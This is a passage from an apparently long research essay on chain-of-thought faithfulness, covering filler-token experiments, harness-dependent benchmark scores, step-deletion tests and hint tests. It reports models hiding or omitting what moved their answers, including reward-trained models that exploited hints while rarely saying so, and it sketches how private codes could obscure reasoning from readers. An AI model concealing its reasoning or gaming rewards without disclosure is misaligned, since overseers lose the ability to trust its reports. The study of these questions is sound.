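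In a second task, 2SUM-Transform, the model must count the pairs that add up to zero, but the code used to disguise the digits is revealed only at the end of the list. The best models scored 95.1% with written steps, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither.

The dots help because the network does calculations at every token it reads. In 3SUM, the calculation at one dot can add the first and second strings while the calculation at another adds the first and third. The next layer can then check each sum against the rest of the list. Pfau and colleagues looked for signs of this by freezing most of a trained network and retraining its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the dots, so the calculations at the dots produced useful results.

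Teaching the model to do this was difficult. When trained only on rows of dots, it scored about 71% on a slightly longer version of 3SUM, no better than without dots. It succeeded when half of the training examples wrote out the sums of pairs, which don't depend on one another. Ordinary worked solutions are poor training for this skill because their steps usually build on earlier ones. When those examples used steps of that kind instead, the model failed to benefit from dots in eight of nine runs.

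Dots also have a theoretical limit, because they add parallel calculations but, unlike written results, carry nothing back to the first layer. Pfau and colleagues explain that a transformer with dots remains within TC⁰, so dots can't replace the written orders of the five cups if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. For a simplified kind of transformer, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of dots needed for even the light switch problem grows faster than any fixed power of n, whereas written steps need only about n tokens.

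Some large models now benefit from filler, usually by a modest amount. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested questions that require a model to recall two numbers and add them. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and fifty counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler had to come after the question to help, presumably because the network can't start computing an answer before it has processed the question.

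The effect of filler can depend greatly on the task and the choice of filler. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), every kind of filler helped Qwen3-235B with a counting task and none helped with arithmetic. On four-digit multiplication, Fibonacci numbers improved accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals or colours reduced it almost to zero. Filler never matched an ordinary trace. So extra computation accounts for some of the benefit of a trace in current models, but on these tasks the written content adds more.

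### A whiteboard and no memory

*State over Tokens* gives another account of how a trace could help a model without being an explanation. Imagine you are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, and every ten seconds you forget everything since you came in. Before each reset, you may read the board and add one word. You would write down intermediate results. You might also do several sums in your head and record only the last result, or use abbreviations only you understand, so a visitor could easily misread the board.

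The paper makes the same points with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number after the first is calculated from all the earlier ones. A program could work out two numbers at a time and write down only the second, so a reader would miss half of the steps. Another program could use a private code, adding 10 to every number it writes and subtracting 10 whenever it reads one. Its notes would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24.

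This account differs from Kambhampati's over whether the content of a trace matters. If a trace is stored state, changing it should change what the model does next. If it works like mumbling, many different texts should do about as well. The small maze models fit the mumbling account better, because the log of another maze can't store progress on the present one. The cup experiments fit the stored-state account, because filler reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. A large model may well use traces in both ways, depending on the problem.

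*State over Tokens* also leaves open whether early training on human writing discourages private codes, as Korbak and colleagues expect. If it does, a model's notes would often mean roughly what they appear to mean, even if they left a lot out.

### What would count against the hypothesis

The maze and dot experiments show that a model can benefit from tokens that mean nothing to a reader, but not that models usually work this way. Kambhampati and colleagues say only that intermediate tokens need not have an interpretable meaning, and their experiments support that. Their advice to stop looking for such meaning requires a stronger claim about the large models people use. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially from small open models, may not apply to the newest products.

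Approximate retrieval is hard to refute as Kambhampati states it, because he allows that related words may help, and that could accommodate almost any evidence that content matters. A more precise test would be to change one intermediate value in a large model's trace and see how the answer changes. A different answer alone would prove little, since any change to the text alters the probabilities. But if the model consistently gave the answer implied by the new value, in varied wording and on problems unlike those in its training text, that would count heavily against the hypothesis, because we would have no reason to expect it if the trace were mumbling. Kambhampati and colleagues ask for evidence "beyond circumstantial" that the tokens correspond to computations inside the model, which would require measuring the network as well as its text.

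The text of a trace isn't enough to tell whether a step does what its words describe. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model's trace many times from each step to estimate how much that step changed the chance of reaching the final answer. In a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and the chance didn't change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, found a wrong sign there, and the chance of the correct answer rose from about 52% to 94%. Both steps sounded equally sensible, but only the second had an effect. It seems to have done what its words describe, which is difficult to explain if the words barely matter.

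## The view that the system must be specified first

On a third view, whether a model can reason has no definite answer until someone specifies which system the question is about. Bubeck and Kambhampati disagree about what a trace does, but both are mainly interested in a model that works alone. Many of the systems people use combine a model with other software. Kambhampati and Mitchell both told Quanta Magazine that leading reasoning models owe some of their success to ordinary software that guides them and verifies their outputs. Developers call the software around a model its harness, and it may also supply tools, memory and second tries. "The model" can therefore mean the network alone or the network with its harness, and the two perform very differently on some tests.

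### Shanahan's argument

Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) presents an early version of this view. Shanahan noticed that people were using "large language model" both for a trained network and for products, such as ChatGPT, that contain one. The network by itself only assigns probabilities to the next token. It can make "Neil Armstrong" a likely continuation of a sentence about the first person on the Moon, but Shanahan thought it misleading to call this a belief, because the network alone cannot check anything. The word would be more appropriate for a system that could look things up and correct itself.

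In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejected some readers' interpretation that he meant chatbots are "just" next-token predictors. He described a series of increasingly capable systems, from the bare network to a chatbot, then to systems that see images, fetch web pages or run code, and finally to robots. He argued that the further along the series a system is, the fewer caveats we need when we use words like "belief" to describe it.

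Shanahan found reasoning harder to settle than belief, because logic works the same way whatever the subject. From "all blips are red" and "this is a blip", anyone can conclude that this is red without having seen a blip. A network's lack of contact with the world therefore doesn't rule out reasoning, but Shanahan worried about whether its reasoning would be reliable. We can trust a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules, because its computation follows the logical structure of the problem. A network might produce the same proof by imitating arguments in its training text, with no guarantee that its next proof will be valid. He suggested placing the network inside an algorithm that enforces the logical structure. The combined system could then reason faithfully even if the network alone did not.

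Shanahan's account of imitation predates reasoning models. He described training on human ratings as slightly skewing a model of human text. That description fits less well when training rewards correct answers, as DeepSeek's does, but his distinction between network and system holds for both kinds of training.

### Five things people call "the model"

For questions about traces, "the model" can mean any of these:

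- the bare network, in a single forward pass
- the network writing a trace over many passes
- many attempts by that network, with a rule for choosing among them
- the network in a harness with tools, such as a code interpreter or a memory that outlasts one reply
- the product, which shows the user an answer and perhaps a summary of the trace

The five cups example shows how much the choice of system matters. A standard network probably can't follow an arbitrarily long list of swaps in one pass, but it may be able to with a trace. With a code interpreter, it could write a short program to track the cups and then copy out the result, so the intermediate orders would never appear in its trace. A user who judges the reasoning by a product's summary may be reading text that a different model wrote.

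Repeated attempts can improve a score without any change to the network. If a network solves a problem 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four is right is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. To benefit from the extra attempts, the system has to recognise the right answer. A program that tests each answer could identify it, but a majority vote would fail if most attempts gave the same wrong answer. The programmer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse-engineering software. If the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, a system that succeeded on 70% of single attempts would get the same score.

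Some testing organisations already separate these cases. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes between models that answer without extended reasoning, reasoning systems, and systems that entrants build specially for its competitions.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves, and is scored on how few moves it needs compared with people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it did so in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% in the standard one. The gap was even larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% in an adapted setup and 49.8% in the standard one.

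The setups differ mainly in memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward the notes that a model selects. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories (compaction).

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played without these features. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest messages. With both features on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

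Neither feature gives a model the rules of a game. The 30 points that GPT-6.2 Astra lost in the standard setup therefore show that it plays less well when it can't return to its earlier reasoning, not that it is unable to work out unfamiliar rules.

The harness can also change how useful longer reasoning appears to be. ARC Prize tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra at six settings for reasoning effort. In the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum, although it scored 35.2% at "none". In the adapted harness, all six scores were between 96.7% and 99.9%. The standard results alone might suggest that the model needs to reason at length to play well. The adapted results suggest that the setting hardly matters, although scores so close to 100% leave little room for a difference. The "none" setting also doesn't mean that the model wrote no text.

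In another harness, called PRO-LONG, GPT-6 Astra could run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to find routes and to handle combat and moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

ARC Prize now reports the standard and adapted scores separately on its leaderboard because it considers them measures of different things. The standard harness tests models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapted one tests how well a model works with the memory features its developer designed for it. But ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary table, has only one column for ARC-AGI-3, which lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% without naming the harness. The lower score comes from the standard harness and the higher one matches the adapted harness, so a reader who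 attributes the whole difference to a better network will overestimate the improvement. Comparing GPT-5.6's score with GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness would be fairer, and would still show a large gain.

### The unit distance proof

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. For decades, mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that what it called a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved this by finding an infinite family of better arrangements.

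A checker counts as part of the system only if it is used before the answer is finished. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean, a program that checks proofs, so its results come from both the network and the checker. Bubeck denied that OpenAI's model used any such tool. External mathematicians checked the finished proof, which is a strong reason to believe the result, but their check came too late to have helped the model find it.

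A check could also contribute by selecting among attempts. If experts had picked one promising proof from hundreds of failures, they would deserve part of the credit. Quanta Magazine writes that the model solved the problem "in one shot", which could mean that OpenAI ran it only once or that one run, perhaps of many, produced the whole solution.

Another problem is that the chain of thought OpenAI released is only a rewritten summary. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the published proof was also rewritten. Readers therefore can't tell from these texts how many failed attempts the model wrote, or whether the final argument depended on particular steps in the trace. The case is strong evidence that an AI system can find new mathematics, but much weaker evidence about what its trace contributed.

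### Paper and instruments

One objection is that people also reason with help. Few mathematicians could do their work without paper, but we still credit them with the reasoning. Shanahan himself points out that people establish what is true by looking, consulting books and arguing with their peers. If a notebook can be part of a person's reasoning, it seems arbitrary to exclude a model's memory or code interpreter.

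ARC-AGI-3 shows how hard it is to set the boundary of the system neutrally. PRO-LONG gave the model more help than the human testers had, since they had no scratch pad or code interpreter. The standard harness arguably gives the model less help than they had, because it can carry its thinking from one move to the next only through notes, while the testers could remember theirs.

This is a good argument against treating the bare network as the only thing that could really reason. We still need to specify the system, because if there is no natural boundary, listeners can't guess which one a speaker has in mind. When we say a person can do long division, listeners usually assume she has a pencil. There is no such shared assumption about language models, and the same model's score can vary a lot with the system around it. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3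 for Claude Opus 5, a model listed at 30.16% on the leaderboard, though the two scores may come from different sets of games.

Specifying the setup matters when the answer would change from one setup to another. If a model solves the apple problem in every reasonable setup, we can say so without listing them all.

### If the answers are right

Many users may not care which part of a system produced an answer, as long as it is right. Bubeck takes this view, saying it is "more productive to talk about what they can do". An example from Mitchell supports him. AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein shapes, relies on statistical associations that nobody understands, yet it seems to work. When someone can check each result, as mathematicians did with the unit distance proof, where it came from doesn't affect whether it is true.

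Where a correct answer comes from matters more when people have to predict how a system will do on the next task. Suppose an AI system writes excellent proofs because Lean rejects its bad ones. A law firm that bought it to draft contracts would have no equivalent of Lean, so the network's unchecked error rate would matter. A company whose software deletes a model's reasoning after every request should likewise give more weight to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% than to its 100%. Mitchell wants "the right answer for the right reason" so that people can trust these systems, including in areas where checking is difficult. Gary Marcus makes a similar complaint in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), where he is less confident about both what Astra can do and what it can't because he knows so little about how it works.

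Researchers can't always tell which part of a system produced its result. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system built on a Qwen model. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, independent agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, and then a refiner inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices in design, training and how the model is run. The parts of such a system may depend on one another so much that credit can't be meaningfully divided among them. Researchers can still remove one part, keep the rest fixed and measure the change, which is often enough for someone who needs to know how the system will perform without that part.

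### What a claim about reasoning should state

A claim that a model reasoned its way to a result should therefore say:

- which network it used, and whether the design can carry intermediate results forward without writing them
- how long the trace was, or at least the setting for reasoning effort
- how many attempts the system made and how it chose among them
- which tools and what kind of memory it had
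- what checked the work, and whether this happened before or after the answer was final
- which text people examined, whether the raw trace, a summary or only the answer

Someone might cite Astra's 100% score as evidence that "AI can now reason through games it has never seen". The network is GPT-6.2 Astra, whose design is a trade secret, so outsiders can't tell how much it computes without writing anything down. ARC Prize's summary table doesn't give the effort setting or the number of attempts behind the score. The system kept its private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The games provided a check, because every move returned a new picture of the board, which could reveal a wrong guess about the rules. ARC Prize could not see the private reasoning that the adapted harness preserved for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so the best scores come from the setup in which outsiders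 can read less of the model's reasoning.

A more careful version would be: "GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set of unfamiliar games with its private reasoning preserved between moves, compared with 70.3% in the standard setup." This leaves open whether the preserved reasoning describes how the model chose its moves.

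## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

The simplest way to find out whether an answer depends on a trace is to edit the trace and see if the answer changes. Researchers can do this without looking inside the network, because a model will continue from an edited trace as it would from its own. In the apple problem, where the model writes "23 − 20 = 3" and then "3 + 6 = 9", a researcher could:

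- cut the trace short after the first line and ask for the answer
- insert a mistake by changing the 3 to a 4, then let the model carry on
- paraphrase the lines, so that the first becomes "taking 20 from 23 leaves 3"
- delete the first line and keep the second

Cutting a trace short shows how early the model could have answered. Inserting a mistake shows whether the error carries through to the answer. Paraphrasing the trace would remove its benefit if that benefit came from a private code like the one with "violin" and "harbour". Deleting a single line and keeping the rest tests whether the answer depends on that line.

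### The first experiments

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) established the approach for this research, using the first three edits and a filler test. The study tested a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, whose traces averaged only four sentences. On three sets of school science questions, the trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it did so more than 60% of the time, and the model rarely reached its eventual answer before the last two sentences.

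In one AQuA problem, 30% of the people in an invented country own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to work out what share of the whole population owns at least four. It correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. Lanham and colleagues then replaced the 24% in the trace with 20%. The model went on to calculate 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%, although the question still gave 24%. They report that the model often chose an option close to its wrong result. The answer changed with the number in the trace, which is hard to reconcile with Kambhampati's comparison to mumbling.

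An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model rewrites the rest of the trace after the mistake, so it may correct the error. In that case, the answer stays the same because the model used the text containing the mistake. Paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy, which suggests this model wasn't relying on a code hidden in its choice of words.

Answers can also depend heavily on a trace without becoming much more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, traces raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the trace more than they did on any other task except AQuA. This can happen when a trace changes many answers but spoils nearly as many as it corrects.

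### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied the deletion test to 16 models, on up to six tasks each. They asked each model to think step by step, and then they split its response into sentences. They removed one sentence, showed the model the question with the remaining sentences, and asked for the answer again. On 486 medical exam questions, only 1.7% of deletions changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer. When they kept just one sentence, the model still gave its original answer 89% of the time. They call this kind of reasoning "decorative".

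OpenAI's o4-mini was at the other extreme. When it judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, 88% of deletions changed its answer. Basu and Chakraborty attribute this to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, but the figure is doubtful. With one sentence left in place, o4-mini repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time, though guessing between the two possible answers would match it about half the time. Many of its replies probably contained no answer that the scoring program could recognise, and the program would have counted those as changes. Fixing an earlier fault in the same program cut the share of sentences that Claude appeared to depend on in a news-sorting task from 73% to 3.5%.

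The o4-mini result has a second problem. OpenAI doesn't release the model's raw trace, so the deleted sentences came from its visible reply, and the model could produce new hidden reasoning when asked again. The scoring fault is less likely to explain Claude's low figure, since unrecognised answers would have raised it, but that doesn't settle what the figure shows about Claude's reasoning.

### Two lines with the same fact

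A shop receives 17 boxes of 24 pens, and 39 of the pens are faulty. How many work? Suppose a model writes two lines before it answers:

1. 17 × 24 = 408.
2. Check: 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which makes 408.

Suppose also that this model can subtract 39 from a number in a single pass, but can't do the multiplication and the subtraction together.

| Lines left in the trace | Where the model can find 408 | Answer |
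|---|---|---|
| Both | Either line | 369 |
| Only the first | The first line | 369 |
| Only the check | The check | 369 |
| Neither | Nowhere | Wrong |

If a trace states a necessary result on two lines, deleting either line doesn't change the answer, so a test that removes one line at a time would label both decorative. Yet the model needs at least one of them to get the answer. Traces contain a lot of this repetition because models restate results and check them.

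Basu and Chakraborty recognise this objection and try to rule it out mathematically. If a trace contains k independent routes to the answer, they argue, deleting one step can break at most one of them, so

necessity ≤ 1/k,

where necessity is the share of deletions that change the answer. For GPT-5.4 on film reviews, necessity was 0.1%, and they conclude that the trace would have to contain at least 1,000 separate routes, which is absurd. But the inequality rearranges to k ≤ 1/necessity, so 1,000 is the most routes there could be, and it sets no minimum. The pen trace has two routes and a necessity of zero.

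A model can also recompute a missing step. If someone deletes "3 + 6 = 9" from the apple trace, the model can add 3 and 6 in the pass that writes the answer. The deleted line may still have supplied the 9 in the original run, so getting the same answer without it doesn't show that the model never used it.

On easy questions the model may not need a trace. Claude could probably answer many of the medical questions from what it learned in training, so deleting every sentence would make no difference either. This is the only one of the three explanations in which the whole trace is dispensable, and deleting single sentences can't distinguish it from the other two. Basu and Chakraborty also compared answers with and without traces. On grade-school mathematics, Kimi-K2.5 scored 96% with a trace and 2% without, though only 1.4% of single deletions changed its answer. This would be a real example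 of the pen problem, but the model also scored 3% without a trace on the two-way film reviews, so the low scores may again be due to missing answers.

### Removing as much as possible

Removing many steps together avoids the problem of repeated facts. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, tested five small and medium-sized reasoning models on competition mathematics. To ensure that the trace contributed to correct answers, they kept only problems that a model got wrong at least four times out of five without one. They cut each trace off at the first point where it was enough for the model to answer correctly, and removed any sentence that gave the answer away. Then they kept deleting sentences as long as the model still answered correctly at least four times out of five.

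On average, 18% to 31% of the sentences remained, depending on the model and the problem set. So most of the sentences were unnecessary, even on problems that required the trace. The remaining sentences formed a short chain of steps that no longer had substitutes.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, cut traces from the end instead. They took correct traces from four reasoning models, stopped the model after the first step, then after the second, and so on, and recorded the earliest point at which it answered correctly. On average, between 61% and 93% of the steps came after that point. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B answered correctly after only the first step in more than half of their correct traces.

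These percentages probably overstate the waste. An early lucky guess counts as a success even if the model would have changed its answer a step later. The later steps include checks, and a check that finds no error always looks unnecessary afterwards. The shortest version tested had one step, so the measure can't separate problems that needed one step from problems that needed none.

Zhai and colleagues also gave the shortened traces to a different model, GPT-4o-mini. On competition problems, Qwen3-30B could do without 91% of its own steps, but GPT-4o-mini could do without only 31% of them. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 is better at reading its own style. Qwen3, which is stronger at mathematics, may also have worked out the missing steps itself, as in the apple example.

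### Changing the numbers

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, at Northeastern University and Berkeley, designed a test that partly meets the objection about repeated facts. They alter the numbers in a step by one, two or three, and measure how far the model's confidence in its original answer moves. Then they repeat the comparison after altering the numbers in all the earlier steps as well, so that the step no longer has accurate neighbours to back it up. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

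score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

In the pen trace, altering the check would have little effect if the first line still read 408. If the first line read 410 instead, a model that used the check would assign 369 a higher probability with a correct check than with a wrong one.

Many steps in real traces failed even this test. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, meaning they changed the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point on average. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In one trace, the model calculated the side of an octagon as about 4.142 inches, wrote that it would compute the value "more accurately", and got 4.142 again. Every sentence of that check scored below 0.005, so the check seems to have contributed nothing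 even when the earlier figures were wrong.

The scores do reflect real differences in how much the steps matter. Removing the lower-scoring half of Nemotron's steps preserved most of its accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. But a low score doesn't always mean that the model didn't use a step, because Zhao and colleagues ask for the final answer immediately after the step they are testing. Near the start of a long solution, the model may have almost no chance of answering correctly, whether the step is correct or not. The step would then score close to zero even if everything later builds on it. This may partly explain why later steps tended to score higher. A single accurate line among many altered ones is also a weak signal, and a model that follows the altered lines hasn't necessarily ignored the accurate one.

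### Whether readers can tell which steps matter

If the wording of a trace showed which steps mattered, readers could focus on those. Du and colleagues, who restarted traces from each step, tested whether language models acting as judges could identify these steps from the wording. They counted a step as consequential if it shifted the chance of reaching the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In traces that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its thinking mode off, 1.8% of the steps were consequential.

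The judges saw only the text. The best judge not trained for the task, Qwen3.6-27B, scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training one helped, mostly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. It scored roughly half of the possible maximum on those traces, but only 10% to 20% on correct ones. Wrong traces may be easier because they often end with an answer that doesn't follow from the earlier steps, which is easy to spot.

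The answer can depend on steps outside the 1.8%, because the model can write a missing step again at each restart. In the cups problem, a model that has reached BCADE and must swap positions 1 and 5 will almost certainly write ECADB. Writing that step therefore barely changes the chance of success, although the rest of the solution depends on it. Du and colleagues make the same point about logical expressions and say their measure is meant to find the moments when the outcome was in doubt.

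Nikankin and colleagues decided which steps mattered by deleting them, and their judge did little better. Given the problem and the trace, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a sentence could be removed at most 60% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Neither group tested human readers, but two different definitions of importance gave similar results, so anyone who picks out the crucial steps of a correct solution by reading it should expect to be wrong often.

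### Sufficient and necessary

Some of the confusion in this research comes from running together what a trace contains and what the model does with it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, separate the two using a prompt P, a trace C and an answer A. A trace is sufficient if it settles the answer for someone who reads nothing else, which they write as

H(A | C) is low,

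where H measures the uncertainty that remains about A once C is known. A trace is necessary if disturbing it changes A. They also ask whether the trace includes everything in the prompt that influenced the answer, which is a question about reporting.

By these definitions, the doctor's note about the rash is sufficient but unnecessary, while the woman's list about the job is necessary even though it omits her friend. A reader can judge sufficiency from the transcript alone, but establishing necessity requires an intervention.

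Measures of whether a model's answer depends on its trace can disagree. Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 on questions with a planted hint, and Qwen3's traces mentioned using the hint much more often. They also blocked each model from reading its trace while it answered and measured how far the probabilities of the answers shifted. They expected a larger shift for Qwen3 but found a smaller one, so they consider this measure unreliable on its own. Qwen3's answers may instead have depended less on its traces, even though those traces reported its influences better.

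The preferred measure calculates how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each token, then what share of that sensitivity comes from the trace. It ranked the two models as expected, but this supports the measure only if reporting the use of a hint is a good guide to how much the answer depends on the trace.

### When dependence rises

These experiments used different methods, but their results mostly agree that answers depend more on the trace when the problem is harder for the model. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) measured what share of a trace could be removed at three levels of difficulty, and found that the share fell from each level to the next as problems got harder.

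| Source and measure | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues: answers that the trace changed | School science: under 10% | Algebra problems: over 60% |
| Zhai and colleagues: steps that a 7-billion-parameter R1 model could do without | Level 1 mathematics: 73% | Level 5 mathematics: 46% |
| *Minimal Cores*: removable share of the trace | Easy problems: 58% | Hard problems: 34% |
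| Basu and Chakraborty: deletions that changed Claude's answer | Invented reviews with one clue: 3% | Reviews with conflicting clues: 35% |

The last row comes from a controlled experiment on film reviews. A review that says only that a film was terrible gives the model nothing to weigh up. If a review describes terrible acting but a beautiful story, a sentence about the acting in the model's reasoning can change its answer, and deleting that sentence may change it back. The model's answers depended on about a third of its reasoning sentences in this experiment, although the same model's answers to medical questions seemed not to depend on its reasoning.

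The percentages in different rows aren't comparable. Even within one study, they depend on what counts as a step. *Minimal Cores* found a removable share of 51% when each sentence counted as a step and 33% when each paragraph did. Asking for a concise trace also reduced the share, from 46% to 32%, presumably because the model repeated itself less.

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the problem. Lanham and colleagues gave models of several sizes addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers. The larger models more often gave the same answer with and without a trace, and every model did so more often on the shorter problems. On seven of the eight multiple-choice tasks, writing a trace changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models generally had fewer low-scoring steps. Both results could be true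 despite seeming opposed, because a large model could need a trace on fewer problems and still waste fewer words when it writes one.

Comparisons between commercial models are less reliable. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) compared answers with and without a reasoning trace on 100 grade-school problems. The answers differed 54% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. When Mehta drew five traces per problem instead of one, Claude's figure rose to 89%. Taking more samples from the same model on the same problems shouldn't change an average that much, so something else in the procedure had probably changed.

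Training can also make a model depend more on its written steps without making the problems harder. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the tokens of the prompt, the trace and the answer all contribute to the changes in the network. Jia and colleagues let only the trace tokens contribute directly. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters this way on mathematics problems. It became as accurate as one trained normally, and the trace's share of the answer's sensitivity rose during training. How much a model relies on its written steps therefore depends partly on how its developers train it, whether or not they intend that effect.

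## Whether the written steps report what moved the answer

Deleting points from the woman's list would show that her decision depended on them, but not that a friend had shaped the list. To find out whether a trace omits a cause, a researcher needs to know of a cause that should be in it, and the easiest way is to introduce one deliberately.

### The hint test

Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question. A researcher asks the question again and adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the professor's opinion probably made the difference, and a trace that argues for C without mentioning the professor leaves out something important. The full test has four steps:

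1. Ask each question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention the hint.

Models choose their tokens partly at random, so some answers would have changed without the hint. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 questions with four options each. After the hint is added, 300 answers move to the hinted option and 60 move to one of the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one. The hint gave no reason for those 60 moves, so chance probably accounts for about 30 moves per option. That leaves about 270 of the 300 moves to the hinted option due to the hint. If 108 traces mention the hint, the rate is 108/300 = 36% without the correction and 108/270 = 40% with it.

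The correction assumes that a model that changes its answer by chance is equally likely to move to any option. That assumption fails when the hint gives the right answer to a question the model first got wrong, because the model might have got it right on a second try even without the hint.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they put the correct option in the same position, such as B, in every example in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the new question too. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

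Those models predate reasoning models. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

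Further reinforcement learning on results raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. In another experiment, models learned in training to exploit hints for rewards but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is to be expected if the reward depends only on the answer.

### Twelve open models

Young repeated the test on 12 downloadable reasoning models, using 498 questions on academic subjects. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, not counting a sixth kind of hint that only reordered the options. The table shows how many traces mentioned the hint, as judged by two methods.

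| Hint | What the prompt tells the model | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged by keywords, then a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
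| Unethical | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed it | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By Claude's count, the rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B have the same number of parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

Models were least likely to mention hints that appealed to an expert or to their own earlier answer, and most likely to mention hints that involved breaking rules. Young had instead expected subtle hints to go unmentioned most often. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on logic puzzles, mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A rate measured with misleading hints may therefore be a poor guide to how often a model mentions helpful ones.

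DeepSeek-R1's rate of mentioning hints was 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have been updated between the studies. The two studies also used different methods to judge whether the model had mentioned a hint.

### What counts as a mention

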